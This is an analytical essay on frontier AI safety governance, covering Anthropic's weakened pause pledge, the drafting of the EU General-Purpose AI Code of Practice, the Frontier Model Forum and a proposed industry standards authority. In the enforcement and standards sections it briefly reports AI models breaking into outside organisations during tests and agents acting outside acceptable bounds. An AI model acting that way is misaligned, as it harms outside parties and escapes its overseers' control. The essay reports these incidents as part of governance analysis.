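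In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), suggests that careful behaviour may benefit a developer through a "Race to the Top", in which good practice attracts staff and rivals copy it to compete for them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few recruits. If he is right, recruitment lowers the net cost of some safeguards, possibly from 4 to less than 3, at which point a developer would adopt them alone. But he gives no figures, and he has an obvious interest in promoting this account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that stays at the frontier to set an example also pushes its rivals to build faster, which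 does more harm than good if the example is inadequate.

Long delays and protection against theft by states look much more like the first game. A developer that holds a model back loses revenue, while its competitors take its customers and also benefit from the lower risk. RAND describes a security level meant to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible", and expects that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky thought Anthropic might need defences against state-backed attackers within two years. He saw no plausible way to build them that fast except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting Anthropic's models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

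Karnofsky also thinks the prisoner's dilemma is too optimistic a picture of the industry, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the first game, such a company can be modeled as valuing each safeguard at 1 instead of 3. It would get 2 − 4 = −2 if both developers were strict and 0 if neither was, so it would refuse the agreement. Holding it to strict practice would require a penalty above 3.

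### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's 2023 policy was the first frontier safety framework, and the company's later retreat from the policy's central promise is the best-documented case of competition weakening a voluntary commitment. The first version stated that if capabilities outran safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

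Williams and Freund show that the promise always had an exception. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it was enough that another developer would pass, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Competition had therefore weakened the written promise well before Anthropic gave it up.

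Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing protections and promised to maintain them for biological risks. It moved the stronger measures, including security against theft by states, to its recommendations for the industry.

An appendix to the policy retains two conditional promises to delay, which apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic clearly leads, it will hold such a model back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model past that threshold has contained the risk, it will match their level of safety, delaying its own model until it can.

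The second promise amounts to being strict in the first game once everyone else is. Self-interest alone would not lead a developer to do this, since a developer does best by being lax while the others are strict. But the promise does not get anyone to move first, and it depends on each company being able to check the others. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold.

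Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

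The evidence that competition forced the change is less direct than these statements suggest. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but it also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast. Karnofsky puts more weight on design flaws in the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a very damaging pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. Competition is still part of this explanation, because Anthropic would have lost much less by pausing if its rivals had paused as well.

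Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models whose risks are unacceptable. A pause would have been a credible warning, but a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high and then justifies the release will probably not get the same reaction. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without adopting the risk reports that Anthropic introduced to compensate. They argue that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. They nevertheless came to accept the change, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and preferred honesty to a promise it would not keep.

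Other critics think the company has played down what it promised. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cited an earlier description of such commitments that said developers would delay "if needed" until safeguards were ready. The commenter wrote that it would be strange to read into this an unstated exception for when other groups were not delaying.

Later events complicate this explanation. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for Amodei's call for slower progress (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). OpenAI has also proposed common limits. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research.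 The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, and Amodei called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

So one company could still hold back despite competition. But Anthropic postponed the training run by only six weeks, far less than the years Karnofsky had in mind, and it chose the length itself. Rivals can't base their decisions on this kind of restraint, because Anthropic can end it at any time.

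### The case against uniform practice

If voluntary restraint is unreliable, someone outside the companies may have to impose penalties. Amodei wrote in September that regulation was the most effective way to slow the frontier because it would cover companies unwilling to cooperate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* goes further, arguing that common burdens would protect large companies from newcomers who cannot afford them. This objection is reasonable for rules that apply to companies of every size, but weaker for rules that apply only to the most capable models, which take a great deal of money to develop anyway.

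A more technical worry is that common rules would lock in immature methods. If regulators had made Anthropic's 2023 policy binding on everyone, all developers would have had to run full evaluations every three months, keep a sixfold safety margin, and follow a set rule for how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic dropped all three requirements in October 2024. The three-month schedule had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and no one could calculate the right margin with confidence. Anthropic has since had to clarify its threshold for automated AI research twice, in April and July 2026.

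However, a developer that is free to correct its own rules is also free to relax them. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that its new policy extended the interval between evaluations to six months (Anthropic, 2026). The longer interval may well be better, but an outside body would have asked for evidence before agreeing to it.

Developers that all use the same test will also tend to miss the same dangers. Suppose each of five developers has a test with a 20% chance of missing some new danger. If they all use the same test, there is a 20% chance that nobody notices the danger. If they use different tests that fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Real tests would not be independent, since companies read the same research and hire the same experts, so the advantage of using different tests is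 smaller than this. The advantage also disappears unless the developer that finds the danger tells the others.

A common practice may also settle at the level of the least careful member. Karnofsky has found that policymakers are much more willing to require what developers already do than what no one does yet. Rules based on existing practice give a slow company considerable influence over what every company must do. Anterola and colleagues would let any company exceed their proposed minimum, but permission does not change the incentives, because a further safeguard may still cost the company that adds it 4 and return only 3.

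Uniformity would also make it harder to learn which approach works. For instance, Anthropic replaced binding commitments on future safeguards with a public list of non-binding goals. One was to build a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders paid to find flaws through its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence that non-binding goals can produce results, though Anthropic set the target and judged the result itself. Another developer with a binding target for the same task would provide a useful comparison.

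A common reply to these objections is to standardize thresholds and reporting but let methods vary. Every developer would have to act at the same level of danger and disclose the same things, such as the baseline it used, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, what it found and what it did next. Each could still design its own tests and safeguards. Reports in a common format would be easier to compare, and developers could replace a method that failed without rewriting the rule. For biology, where nobody can yet defend a common threshold, common reporting could come first.

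When developers choose their own methods, someone must decide whether two different methods show the same thing. Anterola and colleagues deal with this by having developers share the measurement as well as the threshold, which brings back some of the risk that they all miss the same problem. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry give developers more freedom. Each would make a "strong argument" that its risks are contained, using whatever evidence it chooses. The company admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. It would like third parties to judge, at first through voluntary review by auditors and standards bodies, and perhaps later through governments.

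Even a trusted judge would need a threshold to apply, and developers have conflicting interests in where to set it. A threshold that only one company's model has reached burdens only that company, so its rivals have a strong incentive to support it.

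## Drafting safety practice with many parties

The European Union has tried to manage such conflicts by letting companies argue for the terms they want while independent experts write the text. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was drafted this way between September 2024 and July 2025, in what is probably the largest multi-stakeholder process on frontier safety so far. That makes the drafting the best available test of the Frontier Model Forum's claim that such processes produce better practices.

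The EU needed a code because its AI Act is brief on this subject. Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model (a "provider" in the Act) to document the model and have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These provisions are rather underspecified because legislators brought general-purpose AI into the Act only late in their negotiations, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains.

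### Thirteen drafters and a thousand commenters

On 30 July 2024, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, invited participants to help draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Industry associations, civil society groups, copyright holders, academics, model developers and companies that build on those models had until 25 August to sign up. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and a separate consultation drew almost 430 submissions.

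Participants worked in four groups. One covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means and reducing it through governance, and their work became the safety and security chapter. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had applied. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it considered expertise, experience and independence, and sought a balance of countries and genders. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical measures. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. Participants could speak at meetings, answer polls and send written comments, but had no vote.

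Developers also met the chairs in separate workshops. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, and the timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a fourth in late March 2025.

### From first draft to final text

| Version | Published | Time to comment | Safety and security text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 days | Goals, measures and sub-measures |
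| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days | Objectives, commitments and measures, with the first performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | 16 commitments |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | 10 commitments |

The chairs based the first draft on the consultation and the October workshop with developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Participants then rated every measure and sub-measure on a form, the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), and sent 354 written submissions. The second draft came out 21 days after the submission deadline, so the chairs would have had to read about 17 submissions a day while rewriting the text. In those weeks they also met national officials and members of the European Parliament, according to the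 European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs wrote in their opening statement to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had focused on clarifying the text and adding essential detail because time was short.

The third draft was the last one open to comment. It came about three weeks late, with an executive summary and a website to make it easier to read. The Commission had expected the final code in April 2025, but it appeared 23 days before developers' legal duties began on 2 August.

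The number of commitments fell from 16 to 10 largely because some were merged, so the drop is a poor measure of how demanding the chapter is. The removal of two risks from the mandatory list matters more. The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. From the third draft on, automated research and discrimination were no longer among the risks every signatory must assess. In the final code, developers must still look for further risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each developer judges for itself whether its model poses them. Civil society groups objected that discrimination was already happening, whereas several of the risks still on the list were mostly prospective.

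The other contested point was outside testing. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that industry bodies called the third draft's external risk assessments "burdensome". The chairs kept the requirement but with two exemptions. A developer does not need independent evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exemption could become important in biology and cyber security, where few outsiders have both the skills and the clearance.

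### Privileged access, dilution and unanswered comments

Critics objected to the process as well as the text. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that the separate workshops gave developers influence that other participants lacked. The European Commission explained after the first workshop that developers had the opportunity to discuss the code directly with the chairs because they are its "main addressees". Article 56 of the AI Act supports this reading, since it allows the AI Office to invite developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". The chairs also had minutes taken at the workshops for all participants to read.

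These are good reasons for hearing developers at length, because only they know what a safeguard would cost or whether a test is feasible, but they are weaker reasons for not hearing others in the same way. The chairs did not announce plans for extra workshops with civil society and downstream companies until the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). By then the structure was settled and developers were about to have their fourth workshop.

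The two sides disagreed about whether the code had been diluted. IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, reported that industry groups mostly found the code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters were too deferential to technology companies. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Paul Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Amin Oueslati, argues the second view. Complaints from both sides do not show that a text is balanced, since each side has a reason to complain whatever the text contains. The drafts give mixed evidence. Industry did not get rid of external evaluation, but it gained exemptions, and the list of compulsory risks became shorter.

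It is harder to say whether the comments had any influence. The chairs described their changes in general terms and did not answer submissions one by one, so a consumer group, for example, cannot tell whether its comment changed the final code. In their statement to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible while leaving enough time to deliberate, which is a fair description of the constraint.

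Research on American rule-making suggests that letting everyone comment on a draft does not give everyone the same influence over it. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments on them from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but showed no such tendency towards other commenters. Businesses may have sent better information, and the study could not fully separate that from their political weight.

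### Who signed

The European Commission announced the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some small companies on the Commission's April 2026 list, such as Accexible, were no longer included. They may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time, or they may still be signatories but no longer agree to be listed, which the Commission requires.

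Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes the company as supporting AI safety, and xAI objected mainly to the copyright rules. Its decision to sign the safety chapter is a little surprising, because SaferAI's ratings placed it last for safeguards and monitoring. Either the company intended to improve, or it did not expect the chapter to require much.

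Of the twelve developers that SaferAI's researchers rated, six signed the whole code and xAI signed only the part on safety. The other five (G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA) are not on the list of signatories, and neither is any large Chinese developer. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum as of March 2025 except Meta signed. The code also covers several developers outside the Forum, but signing was voluntary.

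### What a signature is worth

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for that chapter, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. xAI therefore has to show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

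Signing the code does not settle whether a developer complies with the law, because the code gives no "presumption of conformity", as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out. Under EU product law, a manufacturer gains this presumption by following a harmonised standard, and authorities must then assume the product complies unless they can show otherwise.

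The code also affects companies that refuse to sign it. They must report their own measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code's measures. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta, which refused to sign, could therefore spend considerable effort comparing its practices with the code. The voluntary code thus becomes a standard of comparison for every developer in the European market, which probably does more to make their practices consistent than the signatures do.

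Companies that break the Act risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company does not owe a fine merely because it departed from the code.

### The code since August 2026

The AI Office had no enforcement powers during the code's first year, and it treated signatories that needed time to implement the code as acting in good faith. Those powers began on 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code.

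Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

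In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, and legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. Both companies had signed the code, which evidently did not prevent the incidents but gave the AI Office a basis for asking about them.

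The Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents there were and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called for full enforcement. The signatories noted that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

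A smaller group is now working out how to interpret the code. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said that developers may use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. These clauses let a company discount a danger that other models already pose. The AI Office and the companies discussed this limit without the civil society groups and academics who had helped draft the code. The multi-stakeholder process largely ended when the text was finished, although much of the code's effect depends on how it is interpreted later.

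Some interpretation comes from specialists. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, which requires developers to say who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is sound. The report compares these roles with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into a checklist. Governance was the weak point of most frameworks compared with the best of their peers, so the checklist could help a good deal, though it appeared more than 15 months after the code.

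The code leaves enough open that signatories can follow the same procedure for biological risk without measuring the same thing. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological evaluations remain difficult to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also finds that evaluations less consistently address trusted-access programmes, in which vetted users get abilities that a company withholds from the public.

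### Did many parties make the practice better?

The code goes beyond what developers had written on their own in at least one respect, because it requires them to look for kinds of risk they are not already tracking. In other respects it stays close to existing practice. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the third draft's safety measures with documents from more than a dozen companies and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. A relevant passage does not prove that a company already complied, but the drafters were evidently building on work developers had begun.

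Even where the code is better, it is unclear whether the thousand participants improved it. The thirteen experts might have written much the same text without them, and a law backed by fines would have strengthened the developers' commitments anyway. Nobody repeated the process with fewer people, but earlier processes offer a rough comparison. Two that the US Commerce Department ran at almost the same time turned out very differently.

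In February 2013, President Obama ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework for protecting power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure from cyber attacks. NIST asked for written input, held five workshops around the country, published a preliminary version in October and released the finished Cybersecurity Framework exactly a year after the order. More than 3,000 people contributed. NIST's staff wrote the text, which sorts security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and refers readers to existing standards for each.

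Companies in many industries adopted the framework, and it gave engineers and executives a common vocabulary. It is much less clear how many companies adopted it or whether it made them safer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined its use in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), six years after the framework appeared. Twelve organisations selected by the office described improvements from using the framework. But most of the nine agencies responsible for the various sectors had no method to determine how far organisations had adopted it, and the agencies had not collected information on improvements across their sectors.

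Some interests did less well than others. The preliminary version of NIST's framework had a detailed appendix on protecting privacy and civil liberties, the part of the framework that would have restrained companies for other people's benefit. Companies objected that the appendix went too far, and NIST replaced it with a shorter, more general method that a lawyer working with industry had proposed.

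In February 2014, NTIA, NIST's sister agency in the Commerce Department, brought companies and consumer groups together to write a code of conduct for commercial facial recognition. Anyone could attend. After 16 months, the privacy and consumer advocates tested for common ground with an extreme case. They asked the industry participants to agree that a company should get permission before using the technology to identify a stranger on a public street by name. The industry participants would not agree, although Illinois and Texas already had laws requiring consent for some uses of biometric data. In June 2015, nine advocates, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Consumer Federation of America, walked out together.

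The talks continued without them. In June 2016, the remaining participants produced recommended practices that encouraged companies to be open about their use of facial recognition but did not require consent. The process remained formally open to all, but most consumer representatives had rejected the resulting text.

Both processes were open and voluntary, but the parties had different interests, which better explains why one produced a framework that companies were willing to use and the other led to a walkout. A company loses little by adopting a common vocabulary for cyber security, and gains when its suppliers use it too. But a company that must ask strangers for permission loses part of its business, and most of the benefit goes to the strangers. NIST could also draw on decades of cyber security practice and many finished standards, which frontier AI does not have.

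The EU code contains both kinds of question. Its templates and division of responsibilities resemble the Cybersecurity Framework and caused few public disputes. Copyright resembles facial recognition, because the rules would cost developers money and benefit authors and publishers. External evaluation falls between the two. For questions like copyright, adding participants makes the conflict more visible but does little to resolve it.

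### Who sits on the committees

Formal standards committees are supposed to represent all affected interests, but taking part is slow and expensive. *Bias Baked In* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, examined the membership of JTC 21, the committee writing European standards for high-risk AI systems under the AI Act. It reported that 55% of the 143 members it identified worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than a tenth came from civil society. The group campaigns against corporate influence, and membership is a crude measure of that influence because national standards bodies cast the formal votes and consultants may have several kinds of client. Even so, a committee with this membership will hear much more about the cost of a rule than about the harm it prevents.

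Civil society groups struggle to take part in standards work for mostly practical reasons. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found in *Inclusive AI Governance* (2023) that these groups had difficulty with the time commitment, the opaque procedures and the technical knowledge required. Large companies employ people whose job is to attend standards committees. A digital rights group may have one person covering AI, data protection and online platforms, for whom two years of meetings on a single standard is a poor use of time.

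### An expert survey from 2023

Experts from different backgrounds may agree more readily when they don't have to negotiate. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, reports a spring 2023 survey about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. The survey went to 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society. The 51 who replied rated 50 statements and, on average, agreed with every one. All but one respondent (98%) supported several of the practices, including risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits and red-teaming. On average, AI company staff agreed more strongly than the academics and civil society experts did.

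This was useful evidence at the time, since no company had yet published a safety framework and nobody knew whether experts inside and outside the companies wanted the same things. But the researchers chose whom to invite, and 41 of the 92 did not answer. Many of those who did came from a fairly small community already concerned about extreme risks. The statements were also general, so respondents could agree that companies should commission third-party audits while disagreeing about who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether a bad result stops a release. Company staff answered for themselves and did not bind their employers. SaferAI's ratings showed two years later that near-unanimous agreement on principles had not led to similar or detailed commitments.

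### Design choices that seem to matter

The number of participants predicts very little about these processes. How organisers distribute access and decisions seems to matter more, but there are too few cases to measure how much each choice contributes.

The most visible choice is how to allocate seats. Open enrolment tends to favour whoever can send the most people, so some bodies fix the balance in advance. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views in November 2026. A similar rule for the code could have given civil society as many workshops as developers had. Developers could still have explained their technical constraints, and the chairs would have heard civil society's replies before drafting.

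Equal seats are of little use to people who can't afford to take part. In ordinary standards work, the European Commission helps fund organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests. For the code, such support would have mattered most between November 2024 and March 2025, when anyone who wanted to influence all three drafts had a total of 60 days to study them and write comments.

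Independent chairs are probably the EU code's best feature. They kept the text from depending on how many people a company could send, and they could keep external evaluation in the code over industry's objections. Much therefore depends on who appoints them. The AI Office chose the chairs, organised the meetings, judged with the member states whether the code was adequate, and now enforces the law. An appointments panel that included people from outside the Commission would make the chairs' independence more credible.

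Publishing the reasons for decisions would help participants tell whether their comments had been considered. American agencies that issue binding rules must respond to significant comments, and courts can strike down a rule if the agency doesn't. The chairs could not have answered 354 submissions separately in three weeks, but they could have grouped them into perhaps 40 issues and explained their decision on each in a paragraph. This would also have made it easier for anyone to see whether a commitment had been weakened because of evidence or only because of complaints about cost.

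The facial recognition talks failed partly because failure had no consequences. Suppose that a consent rule would cost companies 5 units. If the talks collapse and no rule follows, refusing costs them nothing, so they refuse. If there is instead a 60% chance that the government then imposes a rule costing 10, refusing costs 6 on average, and the companies do better to accept the rule at 5. The AI Act contains such a fallback, which allowed the Commission to impose common rules if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate. Such a threat works only if companies believe it, and in July 2025, a week before the code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the signatory Mistral AI, were publicly asking the Commission to postpone parts of the Act for two years.

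## Safety practice written by developers together

The Frontier Model Forum works with a much smaller group than the one that debated the EU code. Its members' staff supply much of the knowledge, and outside experts join by invitation. In such a small group, people can admit that a test failed or that a safeguard doesn't fully work, which they would be unlikely to do in a public submission. However, outsiders see only what the Forum publishes.

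### How the Forum turns know-how into reports

In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had five workstreams, on biology, cyber attacks, model security, evaluations, and safety frameworks. For biology, it formed an internal standing group of biosafety experts and began holding workshops with specialists from universities, industry and government. For cyber attacks, it brought together people who lead threat modelling and evaluations.

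The Frontier Model Forum uses what it hears in workshops and interviews to write short issue briefs and longer technical reports. According to its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*, it publishes this material only after careful review. Review is sensible because a detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous protocol could help an attacker. But it also lets companies remove details that embarrass them or help a competitor, and readers can't tell which kind of detail is missing.

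Some safety knowledge, such as a newly discovered jailbreak, is worth sharing with rival developers immediately but would help attackers if published. The Frontier Model Forum lists information sharing among government, academia, civil society and industry as one of its three mandates, along with identifying best practices and advancing research. To support research, it worked with several philanthropic donors to set up the AI Safety Fund, which is worth more than $10 million. An independent administrator runs the fund. Its first funding round was for new ways to evaluate what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are.

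### One report from question to practice

The Forum's work on evaluations began with decisions that testers at every developer face: how much testing is enough, whether to measure marginal or absolute risk, and how much of their methods and data to disclose. The Forum published a first brief on early best practices on 31 July 2024, a preliminary taxonomy of evaluations that December, and a technical report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, on 22 April 2025.

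The report defines a frontier capability assessment as a procedure for finding out whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security. Its examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, and some kinds of advanced autonomous behaviour. The Forum presents the report as a "snapshot of current practices" in a quickly advancing science.

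A developer new to the field would learn from this what its peers test for and what they call it. That would give developers a shared vocabulary and, to some extent, a shared scope for testing. A common rule would also need a specific test, a budget for running it and a result that obliges the developer to act, as Anterola and colleagues tried to set out for cyber attacks. A description of what several companies do can't supply that result when the companies disagree about it.

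Members' frameworks did not become more alike on marginal risk, as they should have if members had changed them to match the Forum's reports. The Forum listed the choice between marginal and absolute risk as an open question in 2024, and OpenAI's framework of April 2025 still used a different baseline from Meta's. Anthropic, a founding member, moved away from the Forum's list of dangers. In February 2026, ten months after the report, it dropped cyber attacks as a category in its policy and removed radiological and nuclear weapons.

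The brief most likely to have influenced members is *Components of Safety Frameworks*, dated 8 November 2024. Every member had promised in Seoul to publish a framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which had not yet done so, had three months to use the brief. The next brief in the series, on thresholds, appeared on 7 February, three days before the summit, probably too late to change much.

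SaferAI's scores for twelve developers, six of them Forum members, show no sign that joint work had made members' frameworks more alike, though the scores are an imperfect guide to similarity. In both groups, 16 points separated the highest score from the lowest. On governance, members ranged from 12% to 49%, a wider gap than among non-members. Members averaged 24% and the others 14%. Membership may have helped, but the members are also larger and richer, and three of them had written frameworks before the Forum published anything on the subject.

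The Forum may still have influenced internal practice. Testers who meet regularly could well copy a better way of prompting a model without anyone rewriting a framework. But a customer or regulator cannot confirm such changes or hold a company to them.

### A standards authority without a government

The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would go further than the Forum by setting standards. The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July 2026 that an American body check the strongest models before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would have to attract leading technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards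 body* (2026).

Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled because too few of Trump's officials supported a draft executive order. The companies then continued without the government and tentatively chose the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's outlet had not independently verified the plan.

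The authority would reportedly set standards for three things:

- **Testing before release.** Common tests would make results comparable, provided the authority also fixed how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities.
- **Incident reporting.** The authority would have to decide what counts as an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which AI agents had acted outside acceptable bounds, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the month's news. A rule that required a full report on each would bury the serious ones, and a rule that left the choice to developers would let them leave out the embarrassing ones.
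- **Auditors' qualifications.** Certification could keep out auditors who lack the skills to examine a frontier model. It would also give the companies under audit some influence over who may audit them.

Reports differ on how far the plan had progressed. The Straits Times reported in mid-September that the companies were "exploring" such a body, while The Information reported about a week later that they were pushing ahead with it. The authority had apparently not launched by the end of November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, does not mention it. OpenAI wrote in the post that developers must work together to establish common standards, and that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable ones. It would be unlikely to write this if it had just opened a joint standards body.

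### What FINRA has that the authority would lack

The companies used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private, non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation but works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency.

| | FINRA | Planned authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Nearly every US brokerage that deals with the public | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
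| Who approves its rules | The SEC, usually after public comment | No government body |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a federal court | Not announced |

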